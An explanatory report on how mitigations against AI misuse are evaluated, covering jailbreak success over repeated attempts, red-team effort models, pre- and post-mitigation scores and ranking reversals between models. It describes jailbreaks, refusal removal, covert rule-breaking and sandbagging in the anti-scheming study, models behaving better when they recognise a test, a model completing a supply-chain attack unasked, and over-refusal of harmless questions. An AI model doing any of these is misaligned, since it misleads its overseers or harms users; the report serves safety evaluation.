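If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.10 and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A system that refuses nine dangerous requests out of ten would therefore fail against most people who tried 20 times. Cutting p to 0.01 lowers the figure to 18% for 20 tries, but it is still 63% for 100 tries.

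Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose that 10% of the requests in a test always succeed and the other 90% never do. The average compliance rate is 10%, but a person who picks one request at random and repeats it 20 times still has a 10% chance of succeeding. In general, if some requests are more likely to succeed than others, the formula overstates the chance of success for someone who keeps repeating one of them.

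An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed eventually than the initial success rate suggests. If the chance of success starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points after each failure, the attacker has about a 69% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 18% without learning. A universal jailbreak is an extreme case, because one discovery raises the chance of success on almost every later request. OpenAI's test with a budget of n attempts avoids part of this problem by measuring how often all n attempts fail instead of calculating it from a single rate.

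Bans reduce n, the number of attempts an attacker can make. If the service closes an account after three failed attempts, an attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.10) has a 27% chance per account. To make 20 attempts, the attacker needs seven accounts, and if identity checks add a week for each new one, the six replacements take six weeks. Bans matter most against attacks that need many attempts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that testers sent one unnamed system thousands of automated prompts before its safeguards failed. A service that banned accounts quickly would probably have stopped an ordinary customer long before that.

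One success may not be enough to cause harm, either. If a project needs ten separate dangerous answers, and the attacker has an independent 88% chance of getting each within 20 attempts, the chance of getting all ten is about 27%.

### UK AISI's principles

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step process for testing mitigations against misuse. The developer first states what the mitigations must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what it assumes. It turns a rule in its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the mitigations prevent such use.

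Next, the developer lists its mitigations under three headings. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model, access safeguards keep some people from using it, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The process does not cover protecting the model from theft.

The developer then gathers evidence, such as red-teaming results and tests on fixed sets of requests, and has outsiders collect some of it or review it. It also plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks may appear after release. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the mitigations meet the requirements. AISI sees value in publishing that justification, with redactions if necessary.

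The principles cover what a developer should document but not how many hours of resistance would be enough. UK AISI staff worked with Clymer and colleagues on a method for determining that number, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several.

### From attack effort to residual risk

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model would be dangerous without mitigations. The developer must show that expected harm from the released version stays below a set level. They consider novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

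Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of such a project, and keep it from the team that builds the mitigations. Red teamers then try to get useful answers to the requests, in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the helpful-only model's answer, so this post-mitigation test can't work without a pre-mitigation version. The red teamers should be more skilled than the novices, earn bonuses for success and own no shares in the company.

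The test produces a curve for each red teamer that relates time spent getting past the mitigations to requests fulfilled. The developer adds the time lost to bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the test period. It then estimates the yearly risk as:

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who works for time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the model and again for one with the released model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

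Mitigations enter the calculation through time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests the model has fulfilled for the attacker, Q is the number it would fulfil per day without mitigations, and E(r) is the extra time the attacker spends getting past the mitigations. With mitigations in place, an attacker takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and some attackers give up before then.

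This example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack does $50 million of damage. Only people who finish the work can succeed, and they have a 10% chance. The work takes 12 months without AI and 3 months with the unmitigated model, and it requires 60 dangerous answers from the model. With the mitigations in place, red teamers need a day on average to get each answer, and bans add half a day per answer, so the mitigations add 90 days, or about 3 months.

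| Situation | Months of work | People who persist | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 12 | 5 | 0.5 | $25 million |
| Model without mitigations | 3 | 40 | 4 | $200 million |
| Model with mitigations | 6 | 20 | 2 | $100 million |

The released model raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.5% to 2%. Over 100 attempts, that adds an expected 1.5 successes and $75 million of harm. Without mitigations, the model would have added $175 million, so the mitigations remove a little over half of the added harm even though all 20 people who persist get past them.

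This method makes AISI's seven hours look less reassuring. Suppose a novice needs 20 times as long as the expert, which is 140 hours or three and a half working weeks. If the resulting jailbreak works for all 60 requests, the project takes less than four months instead of six, and many more than 20 people might finish it. The mitigations would work better if the attacker had to keep finding new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer bans accounts and also retrains its models every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has discovered.

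The estimate depends heavily on how many people persist, a number the developer has to get from expert judgement. If 30 people instead of 20 were willing to work for six months in the example, the added harm would rise from $75 million to $125 million with no change in the red team's results.

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. For example, they hold the number of attempts fixed, although access to a helpful model might lead people to try who otherwise wouldn't. They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long the work takes. They call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution could produce false alarms.

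The developer also has to keep testing after release. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears and makes the mitigations useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the limit, because novices need time to finish their projects. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within a month would keep the risk below the limit. There would be no such three-month delay for an attack that takes a few days.

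### Whether the figure is only a lower bound

Bowen and colleagues argue that a post-mitigation test gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could cause, because jailbreak methods keep changing and no tester can try them all. For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI had cautioned that withstanding its attacks does not certify a model as secure.

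The claim is correct for the most capable attacker but not for all attackers. A red team with expert staff, inside information and no fear of bans may achieve more than nearly all real users. Clymer and colleagues therefore use the test as a cautious upper estimate of what novices can do. The estimate fails if someone better than the red team publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy, so they let the red team search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks throughout the model's release.

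Mitigations that an expert can defeat still reduce risk if they make attacks hard enough that some people give up. UK AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable systems can also delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving governments and companies time to prepare. The delay may be short, though. In July 2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

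An attacker can also switch to another model. FAR.AI expects that people will try several other systems if one refuses them. One developer's strong mitigations may therefore do little for overall safety while a similarly capable rival costs $58 to break. Clymer and colleagues' calculation can obscure this because it compares the risk with that of a world without the new model. If that world already contains the rival, the new model adds little risk, however weak its mitigations are.

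The argument from attacker effort is weakest when an attacker needs only a few answers. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to make for such threats, since there is no long project to slow down. Here the chance of at least one success in n attempts indicates the danger better than the average time a red team needs.

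## How much mitigations change the measured risk

Testers measure a mitigation's effect by running the same test on a model with and without it and comparing the two scores. Companies rarely publish both. Some of the most complete pairs come from FAR.AI's research on downloadable models and from the system cards that OpenAI published in early 2025. With mitigations in place, some of these scores drop to zero, others barely change, and a few rise. The explanation for each result depends largely on whether the test measures compliance, ability, or both.

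### Less compliance with the same ability

Bowen and colleagues compared released and helpful-only versions of five Llama 3 models. The released version of Llama-3.1-70B refused 46% of the 39 dangerous chemistry requests, and the helpful-only version refused 8%. Both answered 64% of the multiple-choice chemistry questions correctly. Across the five models, removing the mitigations lowered the refusal rate by 38 to 81 percentage points and changed the multiple-choice score by at most two.

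The researchers also marked whether the open-ended answers were correct, but the automated grading was unreliable. It marked Llama-3.2-3B with mitigations as getting 18% of requests right, which is impossible because the model refused 84% of them. The helpful-only version refused 3% and got 8% right. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B got 15% right in both versions, although the helpful-only version attempted far more of the requests. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the mitigations mostly withheld wrong answers, and Bowen and colleagues put more trust in the multiple-choice scores. The experiment shows that the helpful-only models answered more of the dangerous requests, but it doesn't show how useful the extra answers were.

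Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, made the same kind of comparison across a wider range of sizes. They tested Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). In biology, they measured compliance with 283 dangerous requests and knowledge with mild multiple-choice questions, then multiplied the two results:

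effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference between this product with the mitigations removed and with them in place. To keep refusals from affecting the accuracy score, the team recorded which of the four answer letters the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to answer.

The table shows the biology results for Llama 3, using one removal method that the team applied at every size. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

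| Parameters | Accuracy, released → removed | Compliance, released → removed | Effective capability, released → removed | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% → 57% | 2% → 58% | 1% → 33% | 32 points |
| 3 billion | 66% → 67% | 3% → 70% | 2% → 47% | 45 points |
| 8 billion | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0% → 53% | 53 points |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% → 82% | 18% → 78% | 15% → 64% | 49 points |
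| 405 billion | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 3% → 68% | 65 points |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models grow. The table broadly supports this, though the gap dips at 70 billion parameters because the released model already complied with 18% of the requests. The trend is less clear with a second removal method, which raised compliance to 98% in the 8-billion-parameter model and 99% in the 70-billion-parameter one. With this method, the gap was 73 points at 8 billion parameters and 66 at 70 billion. The team could not apply the method to the largest model.

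A wide gap can reflect good mitigations as well as dangerous knowledge. A model that never refuses has a gap of about zero, because there is nothing to remove, and better refusals widen the gap even if the model learns nothing new. Both effects appear in the Qwen results. With the method used in the table, the gap was only 3 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which already complied with 75% of dangerous biology requests when released. It was 60 points for the 72-billion-parameter model, which complied with 21%. More than half of that increase came from the larger model's stronger refusals. Effective capability after removal is a better indicator of the danger of releasing a model's weights, and it rose from 53% to 77% between the same two models.

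The product is a rough measure. It relies on the assumption that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as mild ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will overstate the danger if that assumption is wrong. Guessing also raises the score. A model that guessed at random and never refused would answer correctly a quarter of the time and receive an effective capability of 25%, not far below the smallest Llama model's 33%.

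The way a team poses and scores the questions can affect a model's result more than the mitigations do. On the multiple-choice chemistry questions, the released 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 22% in Bowen and colleagues' test and 40% in Dombrowski and colleagues' test. Removing the mitigations changed its score by at most one percentage point in either test. Researchers therefore need to take the scores with and without mitigations from the same test set-up.

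These models are from 2024 and relied mainly on refusal training for protection, without the classifiers and monitoring of a commercial service. The results may not apply to models designed to resist tampering. Still, the accuracy of the answers UK AISI obtained with universal jailbreaks suggests that mitigations on commercial systems also leave the underlying knowledge intact.

### Scores that fall to zero

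OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* compares versions of the model from before and after safety mitigations on long written questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. The pre-mitigation version scored 25%, 28%, 59%, 0% and 19% on the five stages. The release version scored 0% on all of them, which OpenAI attributes to refusals. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, the pre-mitigation version scored 83% and the release version 85%, so the release version still had much of the relevant knowledge.

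The zeros therefore measure only the model's compliance with the questions as OpenAI worded them. The post-mitigation score was zero at both the third and fourth stages, but the mitigations lowered it from 59% at the third and had no measurable effect at the fourth, where the pre-mitigation version already scored zero. OpenAI also filtered some weapons-related text out of GPT-4.5's training data. If both versions learned from the filtered data, comparing them would miss the effect of the filtering.

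OpenAI (2025) published results from before and after mitigations for o3-mini, a smaller model trained to reason before it answers. Unusually, these results were based on human judgement. Ten specialists held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation version about radiological and nuclear weapons and rated the risk of each. They rated 61 conversations low, 54 medium and eight high, but reviewers later lowered all eight high ratings. OpenAI then gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the release version. All of its responses were rated low, and most were refusals.

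This comparison probably overstates the effect of the mitigations. The specialists had written their prompts for a model that cooperated, and someone who was refused could have reworded the request. OpenAI also selected the conversations with the highest initial ratings, some of which were probably high by chance and would have been rated lower in a second test even without mitigations.

OpenAI also tested o3-mini on tasks in a web browser. The pre-mitigation and release versions both looked up a published virus genome in 92% of attempts. The pre-mitigation version also ordered synthetic DNA in 92% of attempts, while the release version never did. The mitigations seem to have blocked the risky step and left the routine one alone, although OpenAI does not explain whether the release version refused to place the order or tried and failed.

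The effect appeared only with the browser software. In another set-up, neither version of o3-mini ordered DNA, so a tester would have concluded that the mitigations made no difference. Good elicitation matters here because a mitigation can't lower the score on a task that the model fails without it. The number of attempts is also small. OpenAI reports 10, but 10 pass-or-fail attempts can't produce a rate of 92%, while 11 successes out of 12 would.

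Mitigations also made o3-mini answer fewer harmless questions. On a public set of innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones, the pre-mitigation version answered 92% of those about the privacy of fictional characters, compared with 56% for the release version. On questions about discrimination in nonsensical settings, the rate fell from 100% to 48%. The fall in compliance with dangerous requests can look smaller than it should when the pre-mitigation model already refuses them. The pre-mitigation o3-mini already avoided unsafe answers to 81% of OpenAI's more difficult requests about violent wrongdoing, compared with 93% for the release version.

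None of these drops changed OpenAI's overall rating. Its Safety Advisory Group rated o3-mini medium risk both before and after mitigations, and OpenAI said it kept the second rating the same out of caution. The ratings therefore don't show how far the mitigations reduced the risk.

### Scores that stay level or rise

Mitigations made little difference in many of OpenAI's other tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*, which covers a system that searches the web and writes reports, contains several more pairs of pre- and post-mitigation results. The table shows some of them alongside those for GPT-4.5 and o3-mini.

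| Model | Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 1,520 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-4.5 | 108 short-answer questions on faulty laboratory procedures | 18% | 18% |
| o3-mini | The same 108 questions | 18% | 23% |
| Deep research, with browsing | The same 1,520 questions | 90% | 90% |
| Deep research, with browsing | 350 multiple-choice questions on virology experiments | 62% | 55% |

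Chance could explain o3-mini's higher score after mitigation. With 108 questions, a rise from 18% to 23% is about five more correct answers. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.5 percentage points, so a difference of this size would be common even between equally able models. Both versions answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a difference of five answers is still weak evidence of a real change.

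OpenAI's published confidence intervals don't fully settle such cases. OpenAI calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at a fixed set of questions, so they don't account for variation from the choice of questions. OpenAI acknowledges that this can understate the uncertainty for small question sets.

Another possible cause is that OpenAI trains its pre-mitigation versions differently after the initial stage, which could raise or lower their skill at a particular test. OpenAI also gave both versions of o3-mini a general knowledge test in 14 languages, and their scores never differed by more than one percentage point. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain the pre-mitigation version's lower score on the laboratory questions.

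The difference was larger for an older model, o1-preview. With one set of tools, its pre-mitigation version failed every time to look up the virus genome, while the release version always succeeded. Refusal training is very unlikely to have taught the model to use a public database. Both versions of the full o1 model, which came later, scored 83%. Something in o1-preview's training or test set-up probably caused the difference, so subtracting one score from the other would not measure the effect of its mitigations.

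In other cases the scores before and after mitigation match because the questions, like the mild multiple-choice ones on hazardous biology, rarely trigger refusals. Deep research scored 90% on these questions both times. This is evidence that refusal training left the knowledge in place, but it doesn't show that the mitigations fail, because the test contained almost nothing for them to block.

OpenAI sometimes doesn't test the pre-mitigation version of a model when it expects no refusals. In the deep research system card, it leaves that version out of several persuasion tests, reasoning that the model does not refuse these tasks and so the released version already shows its full ability. In one of these tests, the model plays a con artist and tries to get another model, which has $100, to hand over some of the money.

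OpenAI's own results for o3-mini cast doubt on this reasoning. In the same game, the pre-mitigation version of o3-mini got a payment in 79% of conversations, and OpenAI found that mitigations reduced both the number of payments and the amount of money. After safety training, a model can still accept a task but perform it less effectively, for example because it is less willing to lie. Developers would miss this if they only counted refusals, so they should run at least a sample of such tests on both versions.

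The virology result for deep research shows why the missing scores matter. Its score was seven points lower with mitigations, even though the test was multiple choice. The drop is nearly twice the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain it, but less plausibly than it could for o3-mini's laboratory score. Occasional refusals or a difference in training could also have caused it. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reports only a post-mitigation score of 56% on the same 350 questions. If mitigations had a similar effect on GPT-4.5, it would have scored closer to 63% without them.

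Other changes to a test can shift scores by more than these differences. For some cybersecurity and software tests without browsing, OpenAI adjusted the settings and tools of the pre-mitigation version of deep research to improve its performance, but did not do the same for the release version. Comparing the two would mix the effect of mitigations with that of elicitation. Browsing can also distort scores. With web access, the release version solved 29.6% of professional-level hacking challenges per attempt. Excluding attempts in which it had found hints or solutions online lowered the rate to 17.7%, without any change to the model or its mitigations.

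### When a mitigation changes the test

A mitigation can also lower a score by making the model behave better only when it thinks someone is testing it. This is less of a concern for chemistry questions, where testers can mark the answer, than for tests of how a model behaves when it could break a rule unnoticed.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Scheming means secretly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The study used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason explicitly about written safety rules before it responds. OpenAI also used this method on o3-mini. In this study, the rules prohibited deceiving people or acting covertly.

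The researchers could not observe scheming directly, so they measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after training.

In their written reasoning, the models often recognised the evaluations as tests of their alignment. The researchers found causal evidence that covert actions were less common when models had this awareness and more common when they lacked it. They concluded that awareness might explain part of the measured reduction in covert actions.

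A simple calculation shows why this is hard to rule out. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model realises that it is in a test, c_T its rate of covert actions in those runs, and c_R its rate when it believes the situation is real. Then:

measured rate = a · c_T + (1 − a) · c_R

Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test but does so 20% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 35% of the tests, the measured rate is 13%. If training raises recognition to 98% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, although the model still acts covertly in 20% of the situations it believes are real.

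These numbers are invented, and part of the improvement is probably genuine, because recognition would have to rise a great deal to explain the whole fall. But the calculation shows that a 97% reduction in the test does not imply a 97% reduction in ordinary use. Researchers can narrow the uncertainty by making tests more realistic, measuring recognition before and after training, and comparing runs in which the model does and doesn't suspect a test. The model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to whether it suspects a test, because it may recognise one without writing that it has.

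The same problem affects the pre-mitigation figure. If the model recognises some tests before mitigation and behaves well in them, its measured rate understates how often it would act covertly elsewhere. The mitigation could then look more or less effective than it is, depending on which version of the model recognises more of the tests.

### Pairs for the models of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different levels of mitigation. Testing both on the same tasks would avoid many of the training differences that complicate comparisons within OpenAI's older pairs. The separate results for these models can't be compared this way because they measure different things. FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks in Fable 5 to see what an attacker could extract, while UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions that Mythos 5 took without being asked.

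Another recent test has no matching result with mitigations on. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, although nobody had asked it to. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

Astra's rate was more than four times as high, but this is a difference between two models. There is no matching figure for Astra with the classifiers on, so their effect is unknown. If they stopped nine out of ten of these attacks, Astra's rate would fall to about 3%. If each step looked like ordinary software work, the rate might hardly change. Tests of malicious requests can't show the effect either, because the user in Astra's runs had not requested an attack, and a classifier that checks only the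 user's input would have had no such request to block.

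## When the two figures rank systems differently

Developers often judge a new model by comparing its abilities with those of a model they have already tested. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, for example, its developer may infer that it poses less biological risk.

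When two models have different mitigations, the one that looks riskier before mitigations may look less risky after them, which is called a rank reversal. For example, a stronger model that refuses nearly all dangerous requests may give its users less harmful help than a weaker model that answers most of them.

### The condition for a reversal

Let c be a system's capability, measured as the share of dangerous tasks it can do without mitigations, and let p be the share of dangerous requests that get through its mitigations. A simple residual score is c × p, the product that Dombrowski and colleagues used to measure effective dangerous capability.

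A ranks above B before mitigations if c_A > c_B. It ranks below B afterwards if c_A × p_A < c_B × p_B. Dividing both sides of the second inequality by c_B × p_A gives c_A/c_B < p_B/p_A, so the order reverses when:

1 < c_A/c_B < p_B/p_A

For the two figures to rank systems A and B differently, one system, say A, must be more capable, and B must let through more requests by a factor larger than A's capability advantage. Suppose A has c = 0.75 and p = 0.10, and B has c = 0.55 and p = 0.50. A is about 1.4 times as capable, but B lets through five times as many requests. The residual scores are 0.075 for A and 0.275 for B, so the order reverses.

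Compliance can differ between models by much larger factors than this. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) reports harmful compliance on the same 300 prompts for several small downloadable models. Mistral 7B complied with 91% and Llama 3.1 8B with 0.67%, a ratio of about 136, although the Llama figure represents only two compliant answers. With a ratio near that size, almost any lead in capability would satisfy the condition.

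### How the original order can return

The reversed order lasts only while A's mitigations hold. Suppose that, with probability q, an attacker has a method that defeats both systems' mitigations completely. The residual score becomes:

c × [(1 − q)p + q]

A's score is 0.075 + 0.675q, and B's is 0.275 + 0.275q. The scores are equal at q = 0.5, and above that A is riskier again. But attackers often break one system at a time. If only A's mitigations can fail in this way, A is riskier than B once q exceeds about 0.30.

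q depends on the attacker. By late 2025, UK AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested, so q is close to 1 for them. It is close to 0 for someone who types a plain request and gives up after a refusal. B can therefore be riskier than A when used by people like this, even though A is riskier when used by experts.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If attempts are independent, a system's score after n attempts is its capability, c, multiplied by the chance of at least one success: c × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ], where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

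| Attempts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.275 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.533 |
| 12 | 0.538 | 0.550 |
| 13 | 0.559 | 0.550 |
| 20 | 0.659 | 0.550 |

A becomes riskier again from the 13th attempt. With enough attempts, each system's score approaches its capability, so the pre-mitigation order always returns as long as A sometimes complies.

That result assumes that attempts are independent. If A always answered the same 10% of requests, repeating requests would leave its score at 0.075. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) provides some evidence that real models partly behave this way. In tests of five open-weight models, the subject of the request accounted for 36% of the variance in compliance and the particular scenario for 26%, compared with 15% for the choice of model. An attacker who only repeats a request would therefore probably need more than 13 attempts.

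### What the calculation assumes

The most important assumption is that refusal is unrelated to how dangerous the answer would be. Suppose half the requests in a test are mild and half are serious, and the harm from an answer counts as 1 for a mild request and 10 for a serious one. B answers every mild request and refuses every serious one, so its compliance rate is 50%. A refuses every mild request but answers one in five of the serious ones, so its rate is 10%. A then scores 0.75 × 0.10 × 10 = 0.75, and B scores 0.55 × 0.50 × 1 = 0.275. A is now the riskier system, although it answers far fewer requests.

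Developers usually try to block the most serious requests most firmly. But they may not all succeed equally, so testers should compare compliance on requests of similar severity before comparing the averages.

The calculation also treats capability as a quantity with a true zero, so that 0.75 means 1.36 times as much ability as 0.55. Multiple-choice scores don't work like this because guessing earns 25% on a four-option test. Correcting for guessing with (score − 0.25)/0.75 changes the capabilities in the example to about 0.67 and 0.40. The order still reverses, with scores of 0.067 and 0.20, but A becomes riskier again once q exceeds one third instead of one half, or from the ninth attempt instead of the 13th.

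Finally, the product is accurate only if a model is as competent after an attacker gets past its mitigations as it is in an ordinary test. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, in which case multiplying its full capability by its compliance rate under attack overstates the harm.

### FAR.AI's four models

The numbers in the example are close to those from Bowen and colleagues' chemistry tests of GPT-4o, o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The last column is accuracy on the roughly 400 multiple-choice questions multiplied by compliance with the 39 dangerous requests.

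| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Residual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% | 0.350–0.375 |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | 0.070–0.113 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | 0.055–0.083 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | 0.045–0.068 |

These figures don't establish a strict reversal in ranking. GPT-4o has the highest residual score, but it was also one of the two most capable models before mitigations. No model in the study has the worked example's combination of high compliance and lower capability.

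The gaps between the systems change a great deal. Before mitigations, GPT-4o and o1 are about level, 15 to 30 percentage points above Claude and Gemini. After mitigations, o1 drops to roughly the level of Claude and Gemini, and GPT-4o is far above all three.

o1's compliance was so much lower than GPT-4o's that any lead in accuracy would produce a strict reversal. Such a lead is possible, but it could be at most five points, and each accuracy score, based on 400 questions, has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the study can't settle which model knows more chemistry.

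The compliance rates are even less precise. With 39 requests, a rate of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65% (using Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples). Four compliant answers, or about 10%, give an interval of 4% to 24%, and six, or about 15%, give 7% to 30%. GPT-4o's interval doesn't overlap with the others, so its higher compliance is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals for the other three models overlap almost entirely, and one reply could change the order of Claude and o1. If Claude complied six times and o1 four times, Claude would have the higher residual score, but if Claude complied only five times, it would not.

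Bowen and colleagues could test only released models, so the accuracy scores are lower bounds. Lower bounds don't reliably rank the models by their true ability, because the model with the lower score may have more ability that a better test would reveal.

Another possible problem is that Bowen and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn the multiple-choice questions into the 39 open-ended requests, and GPT-4o was also the model that complied most. A model might be more likely to comply with requests it wrote itself. That seems unlikely to explain a difference as large as 50% versus 10–15%, but repeating the test with requests from another writer would be an easy way to check.

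### Moving the acceptable accuracy from 60% to 80%

Bowen and colleagues sorted the models by whether capability was acceptable and whether compliance was low, rather than ranking them by a product of the two. Their conclusions depended on how much accuracy they treated as acceptable.

| Model | If 60% accuracy is too high | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Needs stronger mitigations before any deployment | May be suitable for deployment, but future models need stronger mitigations |
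| o1 | May be safe through an API if OpenAI secures the weights and prevents malicious fine-tuning | May be suitable for deployment |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | May be safe even with downloadable weights | May be suitable for deployment |

The models are the same in both columns, but GPT-4o goes from being the only model that OpenAI should not deploy to one that it might deploy. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes its cut-offs of 60% for accuracy and 20% for compliance as arbitrary, and the exercise as a proof of concept, not a formal safety evaluation.

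The margin of sampling error on Claude's 55% is about five points, so its interval reaches the 60% line even without allowing for weak elicitation. The intervals for 10% and 15% compliance both include 20%. With 39 requests, the upper end of a model's interval is below 20% only if the model complies with two or fewer.

Cut-offs and products can also give different results. A model with 59% accuracy that complied with every request would count as lacking dangerous capabilities under the 60% cut-off, and might be deployable, even though its residual score of 0.59 would be well above GPT-4o's. The cut-off makes sense if a model below it can't help anyone do serious harm, however willingly it answers. If the potential for harm rises steadily with accuracy, the product is the better guide. A multiple-choice test can't show which is true, because it doesn't measure how much a model with a given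 score would help an attacker.

### CAISI's comparisons with DeepSeek

A stronger candidate for a reversal comes from a September 2025 evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. But when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American reference models responded to 8%.

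CAISI's later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, includes scores for several of the same models on CVE-Bench, a test of cyber skills. The table below combines these scores with the two compliance rates. It applies the 8% figure to both American models, although that figure is not specific to either one. The last column assumes that someone has downloaded the model and removed its refusals with no loss of skill.

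| Model | CVE-Bench score | Score × compliance under the jailbreak | Score with refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 5.2 | Weights not available |
| gpt-oss | 42.2 | 3.4 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 36.0 |

GPT-5's score is 1.8 times R1-0528's, but R1-0528 complied nearly 12 times as often, so the condition for a reversal holds by a wide margin. The condition also holds between gpt-oss and R1-0528, but only for people who use the models as released. Both models can be downloaded, and the original order returns if an attacker removes their refusals.

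The evidence is still indirect, because CAISI measured compliance with malicious requests and skill on a separate set of cyber tasks. A model that answers the requests may refuse the tasks, or the reverse. A single jailbreak may also happen to work better on one developer's models. CAISI's announcement presents the evaluation as a comparison of American and "adversary" AI, which is a reason for an outside group to repeat it. Even so, the order would still reverse if the difference in compliance shrank by a factor of six.

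Weaker models don't always comply more. The small model Llama 3.1 8B complied with almost nothing in the 300-prompt test. The strength of mitigations also varies widely between developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, on Concordia AI's tracking of models from 15 developers in 2025, reports that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards.

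### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to measuring capability and compliance on the same tasks. CAISI used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and tests whether it can build an attack from it. The score is the share of 16 milestones reached across 41 such flaws. For the capability test, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as classifiers. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

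For the safeguard test, CAISI ran ten of the tasks on the public versions and counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused, though with only ten tasks its true refusal rate could be as high as about 26%. If its p is 1, it would rank above Opus 4.8 after mitigations only if Opus 4.8's mitigations let through less than 56% of this work, and above GPT-5.5 only if GPT-5.5's let through less than 53%. The message counts can't be converted into these percentages, because an attack that stops halfway may be useless to the attacker or may already have completed the difficult part.

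CAISI left refusal training in place in every model, so the capability test was not a full pre-mitigation test. If Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 declined some tasks, that model's real lead over GLM-5.2 is larger than these scores show, and reversing the ranking would take stronger mitigations than the percentages above indicate.

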